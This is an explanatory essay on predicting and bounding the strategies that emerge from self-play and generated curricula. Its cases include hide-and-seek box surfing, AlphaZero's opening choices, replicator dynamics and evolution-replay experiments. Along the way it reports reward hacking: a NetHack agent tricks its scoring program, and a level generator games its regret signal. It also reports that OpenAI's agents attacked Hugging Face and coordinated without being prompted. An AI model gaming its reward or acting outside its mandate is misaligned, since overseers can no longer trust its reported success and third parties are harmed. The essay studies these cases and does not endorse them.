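# Forecasting and bounding the strategies that emerge from self-play and generated curricula

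## What are autocurricula, and what would it mean to forecast or bound a strategy?

Self-play trains a computer agent with copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents or partners. Programmers used it for backgammon in the 1990s and have since applied it to Go, chess, video games, robots and language models. Designers write the rules and the goal, but much of the difficulty comes from the other players, which are also learning. The agents often develop strategies that nobody specified or asked for. In a well-known case, simulated hide-and-seek players learned to ride on top of boxes. Much the same can happen when a program, instead of a person, supplies the training tasks. Designers would like to predict which strategies will emerge. When they can't, they would at least like to keep the agents' behaviour within some limit. A method that helps with one of these aims may not help with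 the other.

### Agents, opponents and tasks

Self-play mostly belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action until the attempt, called an episode, is over. An episode might be a game of chess or a lap of a track. During the episode or at its end, the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. After each batch of episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts those values to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward defines success but not how to achieve it, so an agent rewarded for winning may learn any strategy that wins.

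*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes a very simple case of self-play. One agent learns race strategy against an identical opponent whose policy is frozen. Once the learner stops improving, its new policy replaces the opponent's old one and another round begins. In a refinement of this method, the training program saves the learner's policy and adds it to a pool of opponents each time the learner's Elo rating (the measure of relative strength used in chess) exceeds that of the best agent so far by 10 points. Such a pool is a population, which is a set of agents, or saved versions of agents, that train with or against each other.

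The members of a population need not descend from one agent. In *Co-RL*, Li (2026) trained several language models together. The models shared no parameters and got their rewards from one another instead of from an answer key. A model trained on its own judgements can reinforce its own mistakes. Li found that models of different families and sizes had fewer mistakes in common, which weakened this reinforcement. The paper reports average gains of 3.0 to 8.6 per cent across seven text benchmarks. What an agent learns therefore depends partly on which other agents it trains with, and a forecaster would have to take the whole group into account.

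In the racing example the designer still chooses the track. An environment generator is a program or model that instead proposes the tasks or environments on which agents train, and the sequence it produces is a generated curriculum. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a generated curriculum with self-play. At intervals a selection program picks new traffic scenarios for the learning policy and stores only those that rank highest on a measure of usefulness for training. The reward covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. A generator can also be a neural network. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model that handles both images and text takes recordings of agents playing a cooperative version of the video game StarCraft as input and recommends an interesting next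 task. It uses video because win rate gives little information early on, and the substitutes for win rate do not always track winning play. A program that relies only on scores may therefore pass over a policy that is close to a breakthrough.

A strategy is a way of playing a game or solving a task that a person can recognise and name, such as "stop early for tyres" or "sacrifice a piece for position". It is coarser than a policy. Many different networks may carry out the same strategy, and one network may switch between several. A strategy is emergent if training produced it even though no reward or instruction specified it.

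### How learning agents set each other problems

The word "autocurriculum" comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. It begins with a thought experiment about a solitaire game on a 19 by 19 Go board, in which a lone player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The rules have hardly changed, but the second player keeps creating new problems to solve.

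Write J(π, σ) for the average reward that policy π earns against an opponent with policy σ. Suppose the learner has found π₁, the best reply to an opponent playing σ₁. The opponent, which is also learning, then moves to σ₂. The rules and the reward function haven't changed, but J(π₁, σ₂) may now fall well below J(π₂, σ₂), where π₂ is a policy that earned little against σ₁. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of shift in the value of one policy relative to others a challenge. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges, and an autocurriculum is a sequence that arises because learning agents keep adapting to each other. The learner doesn't need to explore deliberately, because improving its score against a changed opponent leads it to new policies.

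They also separate the strategic choice, such as whether to cooperate, from what they call the implementation policy, the sequence of elementary actions that carries the choice out. An agent has to learn both at once. The distinction matters for prediction because game theory can sometimes identify the best choice when the options are few and known, but it is much less useful for predicting the movements a neural network will use to carry out that choice.

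An agent or a group can face exogenous or endogenous challenges. An exogenous challenge comes from outside, as when a rival changes strategy and the old reply stops working, which may lead to a long arms race. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict or poor coordination among the members of a group. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat gains by catching more, but the stock shrinks, and no single boat can save it by holding back, so many boats have to change their behaviour. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations of such commons in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much. But punishing takes effort, and every agent would prefer that another do it, which creates a new dilemma. They suspect that this regress is general, and list a formal statement of it among their open questions. Whether a challenge is exogenous or endogenous depends on the unit being discussed,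 so a greedy neighbour is an exogenous challenge to a fisherman but an endogenous one to the village.

The sequence of challenges is not guaranteed to keep producing new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that has learned rock gives way to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Forgetting can have the same effect in richer games, because old strategies can return once an agent no longer remembers how to beat them. Successful self-play systems therefore generally keep a large and varied stock of old opponents. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect play to approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In very large games such as Go and chess, self-play does seem to keep producing new strategies. Their paper is a self-described manifesto, and its evidence is a collection of suggestive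 cases, many from biology. It explains well why new strategies should appear but gives no rule for working out which ones.

### Four forecasts and a speed limiter

In rock-paper-scissors, an observer can be certain that the next strategy will be one of three and still have no idea which one the population will favour at step 40,000. "Predicting what the agents will do" therefore covers different questions that need to be separated. We can separate them using the example of a delivery firm that hires a courier who has never driven in the town, provides a van, and pays by the parcel.

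The manager might forecast how many parcels a day the courier will deliver by spring. The equivalent for an artificial agent is a forecast of its strength, measured by win rate, Elo rating or test score. This forecast is possible without knowing how the agent will achieve its results, as long as they improve somewhat predictably with practice, computing power or network size.

Or the manager may know from earlier couriers that new ones eventually start to double-park, and try to predict when. This is a forecast of onset, the training step at which a behaviour first passes a stated frequency, such as one stop in twenty. The forecast should allow for the possibility that the behaviour never appears. It works only for behaviours that somebody has already named and can count.

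Forecasting the kinds of strategy means listing the ones that might emerge. A courier paid per parcel might cut through the supermarket car park, leave parcels with neighbours, or mark parcels as delivered while they are still in the van. The last of these is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is measured instead of doing the intended task. Listing strategies that never occur wastes some effort, but the damaging surprises come from strategies the list leaves out.

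Finally, a forecast could give the exact strategy, such as the streets the courier will take next Tuesday, in order, with the stops. For a trained agent, this would mean predicting its moves in detail, or at least describing its play closely enough that watching it would reveal little new.

Success with one of these forecasts does not carry over to the rest. Leibo and colleagues briefly mention an example from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. How often it played different chess openings fluctuated during training, and some that it played most at intermediate stages had disappeared by the end. Correctly forecasting that the program would keep getting stronger would not have helped anyone predict which openings it would still play.

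Now suppose the firm fits the van with a device that holds it below 90 kilometres an hour. The manager still cannot predict how many parcels will arrive, when the double-parking will begin, what short cuts the courier will discover or which way the van will go on Tuesday, but does know that the van will stay below that speed. Bounding means showing or enforcing that behaviour stays within a stated set, without predicting which member of the set will occur. Conversely, even a perfectly accurate forecast that double-parking will start in the third week does not prevent any of it.

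In slightly more formal terms, let a training run that begins from random seed s end in policy π(s). A forecast is a claim about which descriptions π(s) will satisfy, and with what probability. A bound, in its strict form, is the claim that for every s, and in every situation within a stated range, the behaviour of π(s) lies in some set B. The two fail differently. A forecaster who gives a strategy an 80 per cent chance and does not see it appear may still be a good forecaster, whereas one excursion outside B refutes the bound. (Weaker bounds exist, which promise only that excursions will be rare.)

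Bounding a strategy only partly removes the need to predict it. A speed limiter does not prevent double-parking, or driving at 60 past a school, because nobody chose to limit those. Allowing a chess program only legal moves bounds its play perfectly, but hardly helps an opponent predict it. To draw B so that it excludes what matters, a designer needs some idea of what could go wrong, which is already a rough forecast of kinds. But the designer does not need to predict why a system would do something in order to prevent it. A robot without network access cannot send a message over the internet, whatever its reason for trying.

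### Present-day use

Go remains the standard teaching example. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Eric Jang covered the rules of the game, tree search and the neural network before self-play, and later discussed why the same kind of search does not work for language models. The StarCraft, motor-racing and driving projects described earlier all date from 2026 as well.

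Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a company announcement, describes a humanoid robot that learned soccer in simulation by playing recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. For the first few simulated months it could barely walk. Later it learned to get up after a fall, and then to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years, the company moved the policy into a physical robot and had it play a match. The announcement gives no results that show how well it plays, and the training started from a model that had already learned from human data. Still, the company didn't reward dribbling or tackling directly, so both count as emergent. Anyone who has watched soccer could have predicted them, but the company reported them only afterwards, so the announcement is evidence that they emerged, not that anyone forecast them. Skild AI says it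 is extending the method to everyday tasks, and asks what much longer runs would produce on a virtual construction site, in a factory or in a home, where behaviour like tackling would be less welcome.

Language models can train on problems that they set themselves. Usually a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and a check decides whether the answer is right. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three groups. In the first, a single model both sets and judges its tasks; in the second, agents with different roles improve by helping or opposing one another; and in the third, models take part in larger games or teams. The survey found that the work is concentrated in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a compiler or a symbolic checker can verify answers. In other fields another model often has to act as judge,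 and it can be misled by an answer's length, formatting or confident tone. On 150 examples designed to mislead a judge in such ways, GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer 54 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent with written criteria to follow.

A generated curriculum can also stop helping after a few rounds. In one set-up that Yu and colleagues examined, a small mathematics model's average score across a group of benchmarks rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round of training on its own output, and a larger one's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or did harm. They also found that different models produced markedly different collections of questions when asked to invent them without any examples, so it would help to know the starting model when forecasting where such a loop will go.

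The leading laboratories disclose less about their own practice. The clearest statement comes from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs for poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), Brown said in interviews that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to work toward shared objectives. The difficulties Brown describes in this cooperative training are endogenous. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Agents later became able to work together, including in ways OpenAI did not want. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Understanding AI reports that they formed teams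 and divided up the work without being prompted to do so.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September, a group of about 10,000 agents resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, exchanging 2.7 million messages over some 88 hours. The page explains how OpenAI organised the agents but not how it trained them to work together. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown described such groups as a way of applying more computing power to a problem in parallel, and conceded that there is not yet "very good science" on how they scale to that size. A forecast of how groups scale is a forecast of their strength, the kind that requires the least knowledge of what the agents do.

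## Which strategies surprised designers, and would they appear again?

The best-documented surprise in self-play is the box-riding mentioned earlier, from an experiment at OpenAI. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) records what the players did at each stage of training, what the team had expected, and what changed when they altered the settings. These records help show whether the designers could have predicted the strategies and whether a second run would produce the same ones.

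### Six stages of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space. Each game has three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. An agent can move, turn, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It can see other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40 per cent of the game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10, and there is no separate reward for using boxes or ramps.

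At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders began to build forts, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them before the seekers could move. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to prevent this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

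Baker and colleagues believed this fourth stage would be the last, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. No new strategy took hold for roughly 270 million games, more than twice the length of all the training before it. But by about 380 million games, the seekers had learned what the team called box surfing: they brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. In the sixth stage, the hiders learned to lock all the spare boxes as well before building their shelter. This was only a partial solution, and their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

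### Why the rules did not give surfing away

Agents can surf because the movement action applies a force to their own bodies even when they aren't standing on the ground. On the floor, this just looks like walking. But grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so an agent that stands on a box, holds it and pushes itself forward takes the box along.

The designers had built this environment and could read all of its code, yet OpenAI wrote in its post about the experiment that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The rules for moving, grabbing and climbing each look harmless alone, and surfing needs all of them in the right order, with a ramp and a box side by side. A programmer who had checked whether an agent on top of a box could move it would have found the flaw in minutes, but it was hard to know that this was worth checking.

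The value of surfing also depended on the opponents. While the ramps were still free to move, a seeker could take one straight to the fort and had little need to surf. Surfing became valuable only after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. To predict it from the rules, the designers would first have had to predict the forts, the use of ramps and the ramp defence, and then look for a counter to that defence before any agent had used it.

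Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that an algorithm can surprise the people who wrote it because, for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once we know it happened. How obvious box surfing seems after a two-sentence explanation is therefore weak evidence of how predictable it was beforehand.

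*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earliest builds of the game had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers stopped this by adding outer walls and the penalty for leaving the square. Hiders later found another exploit that the designers had missed. They could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and force it out through the wall, where no seeker could use it.

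### Surprises of other kinds

Some strategies win by exploiting flaws in opponents' software rather than by outplaying them. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class at the University of Texas whose students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student bred a player by digital evolution, which copies programs with random changes and keeps the ones that do best. The player won by placing a piece extremely far away, which the rules allowed. Opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the piece, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

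Other surprising strategies are good play that experts had overlooked or rejected. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play for Generals.io, an online game in which players expand armies across a grid and hunt for the enemy's base. The agent learned feints and sidesteps that the paper describes as unseen even among top players. Anyone who knows the game could have predicted feints, so the surprise was how well the agent carried them out. The evidence is a set of replays and the researchers' own judgement, with no count of how often top players do the same.

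Dharna and colleagues give a stranger example from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances set in Europe around the First World War. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version without messages between players. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalled a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland for ground that was easier to hold, later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such play arises because training rewards the best average result, while experienced people keep a safety margin against the worst one. If they are right, a designer could at least forecast that agents trained this way will take risks that experts avoid, though not which ones.

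Generated curricula produce surprises too. In a method called PAIRED, a program designs levels for two agents, an antagonist and a protagonist, and is rewarded more when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. The difference between their scores is used to estimate regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the protagonist's score. Researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, letting the program change the resistance of a joint while the robot moved. Dharna and colleagues report that the program apparently learned to tell the two agents apart, and made the task easy for the antagonist and hard for the protagonist. The estimated regret was high, but training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the program recognised the antagonist.

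That failure follows from the incentives, however, and designers can sometimes predict this kind of failure without running the game. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets tasks for a solver. It identifies a strategy that maximises the challenger's expected reward but under which the solver eventually stops learning. It therefore recommends against playing long enough for the challenger to fully exploit the rules. A person can work out each role's best strategy when there are two roles and simple payoffs, but this is much harder in a physics simulator, with its thousands of possible combinations of objects and movements.

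We cannot tell from these cases how common surprises are. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and Dharna and colleagues curated 26. Neither group asked for runs in which the agents behaved as expected, so surprises make up a far larger share of the published cases than of all training runs. But many surprises go unpublished because researchers treat them as bugs and fix them, so we lack a reliable count of surprises. We also have no count of the runs that produced none.

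### Would the same strategies appear again?

One way to test whether a surprise was a fluke is to repeat the run with another random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs of hide-and-seek with different seeds and marked the same six stages across them. The agents also reached all six stages when each had its own network instead of sharing one, although this took more games. So the sequence does not seem to have been an accident of one run.

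Seeing a strategy in three out of three runs suggests that it isn't rare, but doesn't show that it would appear in nearly every run. If a strategy appears in a share p of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in all three is p³, which is 5 per cent when p is 0.37.

Changes to the settings had a much larger effect than changes of seed. Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation between games step by step and counted the stages that still emerged:

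| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls and rooms | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

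Cutting the teams to one player each made no difference when the game had walls, but removed two stages when it didn't. A designer who had tested team size only in the full environment would have wrongly concluded that it did not matter. In two of the settings that reached only two stages, the hiders learned a different strategy of running away and using boxes as moving shields, much as the hiders in the earliest builds had run off behind a wall.

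The amount of computation also mattered. The standard batch size, meaning the amount of experience used in each update of the network, was 64,000. Runs at 32,000 needed roughly as many games to reach ramp defence, but the paper reports that runs at 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged". OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach the fourth stage in the allotted number of games, so it is unclear whether small batches prevent the later strategies or only delay them. During training, another network estimates how well a game will turn out, normally with access to the whole playing area. When the team limited this network to what the agent could see, training got no further than ramp use on the same computing budget.

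Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which seekers collected food and hiders tried to stop them. The team expected a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner before play began and walled them in with boxes. This "completely surprising" strategy reappeared, with small variations, each time the team changed the penalty for hiders who stood near the walls. It emerged after 35 billion samples of experience with no penalty, 70 billion with a penalty only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion with a penalty throughout. After the first run, a forecaster could have correctly predicted the strategy for the next two and still been wrong by a factor of two about when it would emerge.

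In another variant, food kept reappearing in new places within a central square, and the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. This took 15 billion samples when the square's side was a sixth of the play area's, and 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Someone extrapolating from the first two results would have expected them to build the large fort after much longer training.

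Some surprises recur even with different bodies and learning methods. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for the fastest gaits a damaged six-legged robot could use, given every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, until the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Years later, another group applied a different algorithm to a simulated humanoid and removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell. Dharna and colleagues report that this group also assumed the humanoid couldn't move without its feet touching the ground. It dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. The second group could have found a similar strategy in the published record, so collecting anecdotes has some value for forecasting even though the collection is biased.

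### Two answers to the same chess opening

Separate runs can also agree on the broad course of learning and differ on a particular choice. McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), compared four runs of AlphaZero that started from different seeds. They looked at how each run's network would answer the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening in which White brings out a bishop to put pressure on a black knight. Black has two main replies, a small pawn move that challenges the bishop and a knight move known as the Berlin defence. After a million training steps, two of the networks put 89.2 and 85.8 per cent of their weight on the pawn move. The other two put 92.8 and 88.9 per cent on the Berlin. (These are the network's preferences before it searches ahead, not counts of moves in games.)

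Each of the four networks strongly favours one move, but whichever run we treat as the pilot, only one of the other three favours the same move. A researcher who had only one of these runs might therefore have overestimated the chance that the next would match it. The weight a network puts on a move, even 90 per cent, is not the probability that the next network will favour that move.

McGrath and colleagues were not surprised by the split, because chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good. Someone who knew the theory could have predicted both replies, but not which one a given run would settle on. When several strategies earn almost the same reward, small accidents early in training may determine which one emerges.

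Much else repeated across training runs. The team traced when information about familiar chess concepts, such as threats to the queen, became readable from the network, and a second run gave similar results. The network learned the value of the pieces mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000. The choice of first move also narrowed to a similar degree in three runs. Uncertainty about that move is 4.32 bits (log₂ 20) when all 20 legal moves are equally likely, and by the end of training it had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits. McGrath and colleagues add that the timing depends on the training configuration and would shift, for instance, if the program updated the networks that play the practice games more or less often than every 1,000 steps.

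People and programs have sometimes reached the same strategy independently. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind, who recalled that AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over many centuries, and later dropped some of them in favor of its own. In repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, learning agents have arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other player defects, and at subtler forms of extortion that theorists had described only a few years earlier. The researchers had not told the agents about either strategy.

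### Replaying evolution

Biologists have argued over repeatability for much longer. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from some early point, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. He thought the experiment impossible, but biologists have since run small versions of it, mostly with microbes, which *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews.

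The longest such experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from one clone. They have lived in the same glucose medium for more than 65,000 generations. All twelve evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness. Many gained mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same change in the DNA. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, and it took more than 31,000 generations. This ability let the population grow several-fold.

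The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could restart the population from earlier points. They chose 16 of these points and replayed the population's evolution thousands of times. Citrate feeding evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Some change by then must have made it possible, without visibly altering what the bacteria ate at the time. Follow-up work showed that feeding on citrate would have been slightly useful at the start, harmful after the bacteria had adapted further to glucose, and slightly useful again later.

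Another replay experiment is closer to self-play because both sides were evolving. A virus that infects *E. coli* evolved a new way into the cell, but this depended on mutations that had already arisen in the bacteria. Box surfing similarly depended on the hiders' ramp defence.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that populations under the same conditions usually reach similar fitness but differ more in their traits, and more still in their genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reaches a similar view of evolution in nature, where individual mutations are unpredictable but some regularity emerges at higher levels. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* argues against Gould more bluntly and treats it as settled that evolution repeats itself. Blount and colleagues are more guarded. They find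 that repetition is common among close relatives but less likely the longer two lineages have been apart.

Part of the disagreement is about what "contingency" means. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that the word can mean an unlikely event, or an event that depends on an earlier one and may be quite likely once that has happened. The bacteria in that study showed both strong parallelism and frequent contingency in the second sense. Hide-and-seek also fits this description, because each stage depended on the one before it and the whole sequence recurred with new seeds.

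The comparison is imperfect because a learning algorithm does not change a network by random mutation, and a flask of glucose changes far less than an opponent that is also learning. But two training runs that differ only in their seed are about as closely related as two histories can be, and biologists see the most repetition when histories are closely related.

### Forking a run

Researchers can restart a saved training run to test whether it would produce similar results again. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposed doing this with open-ended search, meaning methods that keep producing new solutions instead of closing in on a single target. Researchers would run a search for a fixed period, split it into several copies that continue with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart. The paper recommended trying this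 in low-stakes systems before the question became urgent. It leaves open whether small early differences would grow until prediction is hopeless or the search would keep returning to the same broad results.

The proposal does not fix a measure of divergence, but a simple one is available for any strategy that we can name and detect. Let p be the share of all runs that show the strategy at the end of training. Take a number of runs, split each one at step t, and let q be the share of one run's copies that go on to show the strategy. Since the average of q over many runs is p, the total variance divides into two parts:

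p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The average of q(1 − q) measures how much of the variation in outcomes comes from chance after step t, and the variance of q measures how much comes from differences in the runs' histories up to that point. If every run's copies split in the same proportions, the variance of q is zero and nothing that happened before step t has affected the outcome. If each run's copies all end up alike but the runs differ from each other, the outcome was settled by step t. A researcher could repeat the exercise for several values of t to find the period in which the outcome is settled. For AlphaZero's reply to the Ruy Lopez, this would show whether the choice is fixed when standard openings first appear, at around 25,000 steps, or remains open for much longer, which four finished runs can't show.

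A fork of a self-play run has to copy both sides' networks, any stored population of old opponents, and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Otherwise the copies do not share a history. Forking can also be slow. The standard hide-and-seek run took 34 hours to play 132.3 million games. At that speed, a copy made just after ramp defence appeared would need about 70 hours to reach the point where surfing appeared, so ten copies run one after another would take about a month.

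The result also depends on how finely we describe behaviour. Copies may move differently but all build forts, so a researcher has to decide what counts as the same strategy before measuring how much the copies diverge.

### How far a pilot run can serve as a forecast

Designers usually forecast strategies by running a pilot before the main run. The evidence above supports using a pilot to predict the broad kinds of strategy and the order in which they appear, as long as the main run keeps the same settings. The evidence is much weaker for predicting which of several equally good options will emerge, or when a strategy will appear once a setting has changed.

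A pilot also has to be long enough. One that stopped after 132 million games of hide-and-seek would have ended with ramp defence and confirmed the team's belief that no new strategies would emerge. After much more training, Baker and colleagues judged that the environment would probably not produce more than the six stages, but that judgement still rests on runs of finite length.

Designers often shrink the batch, the teams or the environment in pilots to save compute. In hide-and-seek, those changes removed stages or led to different strategies. A small pilot may therefore be a poor guide to a large run, even when it predicts other small runs well.

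A few pilot runs can easily miss a rare strategy. If a strategy appears in one run out of twelve, as citrate feeding did, three pilots would all miss it with probability (11/12)³, or about 77 per cent. A designer would need 35 pilots to bring that below 5 per cent, and few projects could complete that many full-length runs.

A strategy that appears in a pilot is much more informative than one that doesn't. One appearance proves that the strategy is possible, and designers can then name it and count it in later runs. Its absence may mean only that the learning method was too weak to find it. Dharna and colleagues describe a task in the dungeon game NetHack in which an agent must reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent trained with a new method achieved an unprecedented success rate of 40 per cent. Inspection showed that it was staying on the first level, where it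 killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance, and when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit, so designers had no warning of it from those runs.

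## Does mathematics limit how far learning agents can be predicted?

Baker and colleagues did not foresee box surfing, even though they had all the code for hide-and-seek. A more careful search might have found it, but some learning processes may be impossible to predict even for someone who knows the rules, the rewards and the learning algorithm exactly. In games simple enough to write out as a table, mathematicians have found that learning can be chaotic, and that in some of these games no computer program can always work out whether learning will ever reach a given mix of strategies. Even so, they can sometimes prove limits on what the agents will do, or calculate their average behaviour over a long period.

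### From a payoff table to an equation

A payoff matrix is a table of what each strategy earns against each other strategy. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it looks like this:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Call the table A, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of a population that play rock, paper and scissors. (They can also stand for the probabilities with which a single agent picks each move against a copy of itself.) Strategy i earns (Ax)_i on average against the current mix, and the population as a whole earns xᵀAx. The replicator equation then gives the speed at which each share changes:

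dx_i/dt = x_i((Ax)_i − xᵀAx)

In the replicator equation, a strategy that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less becomes rarer. Biologists use the equation as a basic model of evolution. Boone and Piliouras (2019) explain in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that it also describes a kind of learning. In an algorithm called multiplicative weights, an agent multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that is larger for strategies that did better, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When the steps are infinitely small, this algorithm becomes the replicator equation.

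The replicator equation does not model how new strategies arise in self-play. A share that starts at zero stays at zero, so a strategy can spread only if the table has a row for it and some agent already plays it. Nobody had written a row for box surfing. Results about the equation therefore concern how agents will mix strategies already on a list, which is an easier problem than predicting which strategies belong on it.

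### Firm limits on an endless cycle

Suppose half the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper, and a quarter plays scissors. Rock earns 0, because its wins over scissors cancel its losses to paper. Paper earns 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so paper spreads and scissors declines. Once paper is common, rock does badly and scissors recovers, and the population keeps cycling.

One player's win is always another's loss, so the average payoff is zero and the replicator equation becomes:

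dx₁/dt = x₁(x₃ − x₂)
dx₂/dt = x₂(x₁ − x₃)
dx₃/dt = x₃(x₂ − x₁)

The three brackets are the proportional growth rates of the shares, and they add up to zero. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of those of its factors, so the product x₁x₂x₃ never changes. *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) gives this product as one of exactly two quantities that the game conserves. The other is the sum of the shares.

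At the start the product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1/32. If rock has share x, the other two shares add up to 1 − x, and their product is at most (1 − x)²/4, when they are equal. So rock can have share x only if x(1 − x)²/4 is at least 1/32, which is true when x is between (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19, and 0.5. The same calculation works for paper and scissors, so every share always stays between about 0.19 and 0.5.

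The exact mix at a distant date is harder to predict. Boone and Piliouras show that play repeats the same cycle indefinitely, but that cycles from different starting points take different amounts of time. An observer who measures the starting mix slightly wrongly will therefore get the length of the cycle slightly wrong, and the error in the forecast will grow with each cycle. If the length is out by 1 per cent, the forecast will be half a cycle out after 50 cycles and may well be wrong about which strategy is most common. A small measurement error hardly changes the limits of 0.19 and 0.5, so the mix is still easy to bound.

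The limits depend on the shares changing smoothly. Multiplicative weights changes them in jumps, and in rock-paper-scissors each jump from an unequal mix slightly reduces the product of the shares. With a step size of 0.1, the first jump from the mix above reduces it by about 0.05 per cent. At that rate the product would halve in roughly 1,500 steps, and the shares would swing more widely. Boone and Piliouras note that in such step-by-step versions of zero-sum games, play drifts outward until some strategies have almost vanished. A bound proved for the smooth equation may therefore fail for the algorithm an agent uses.

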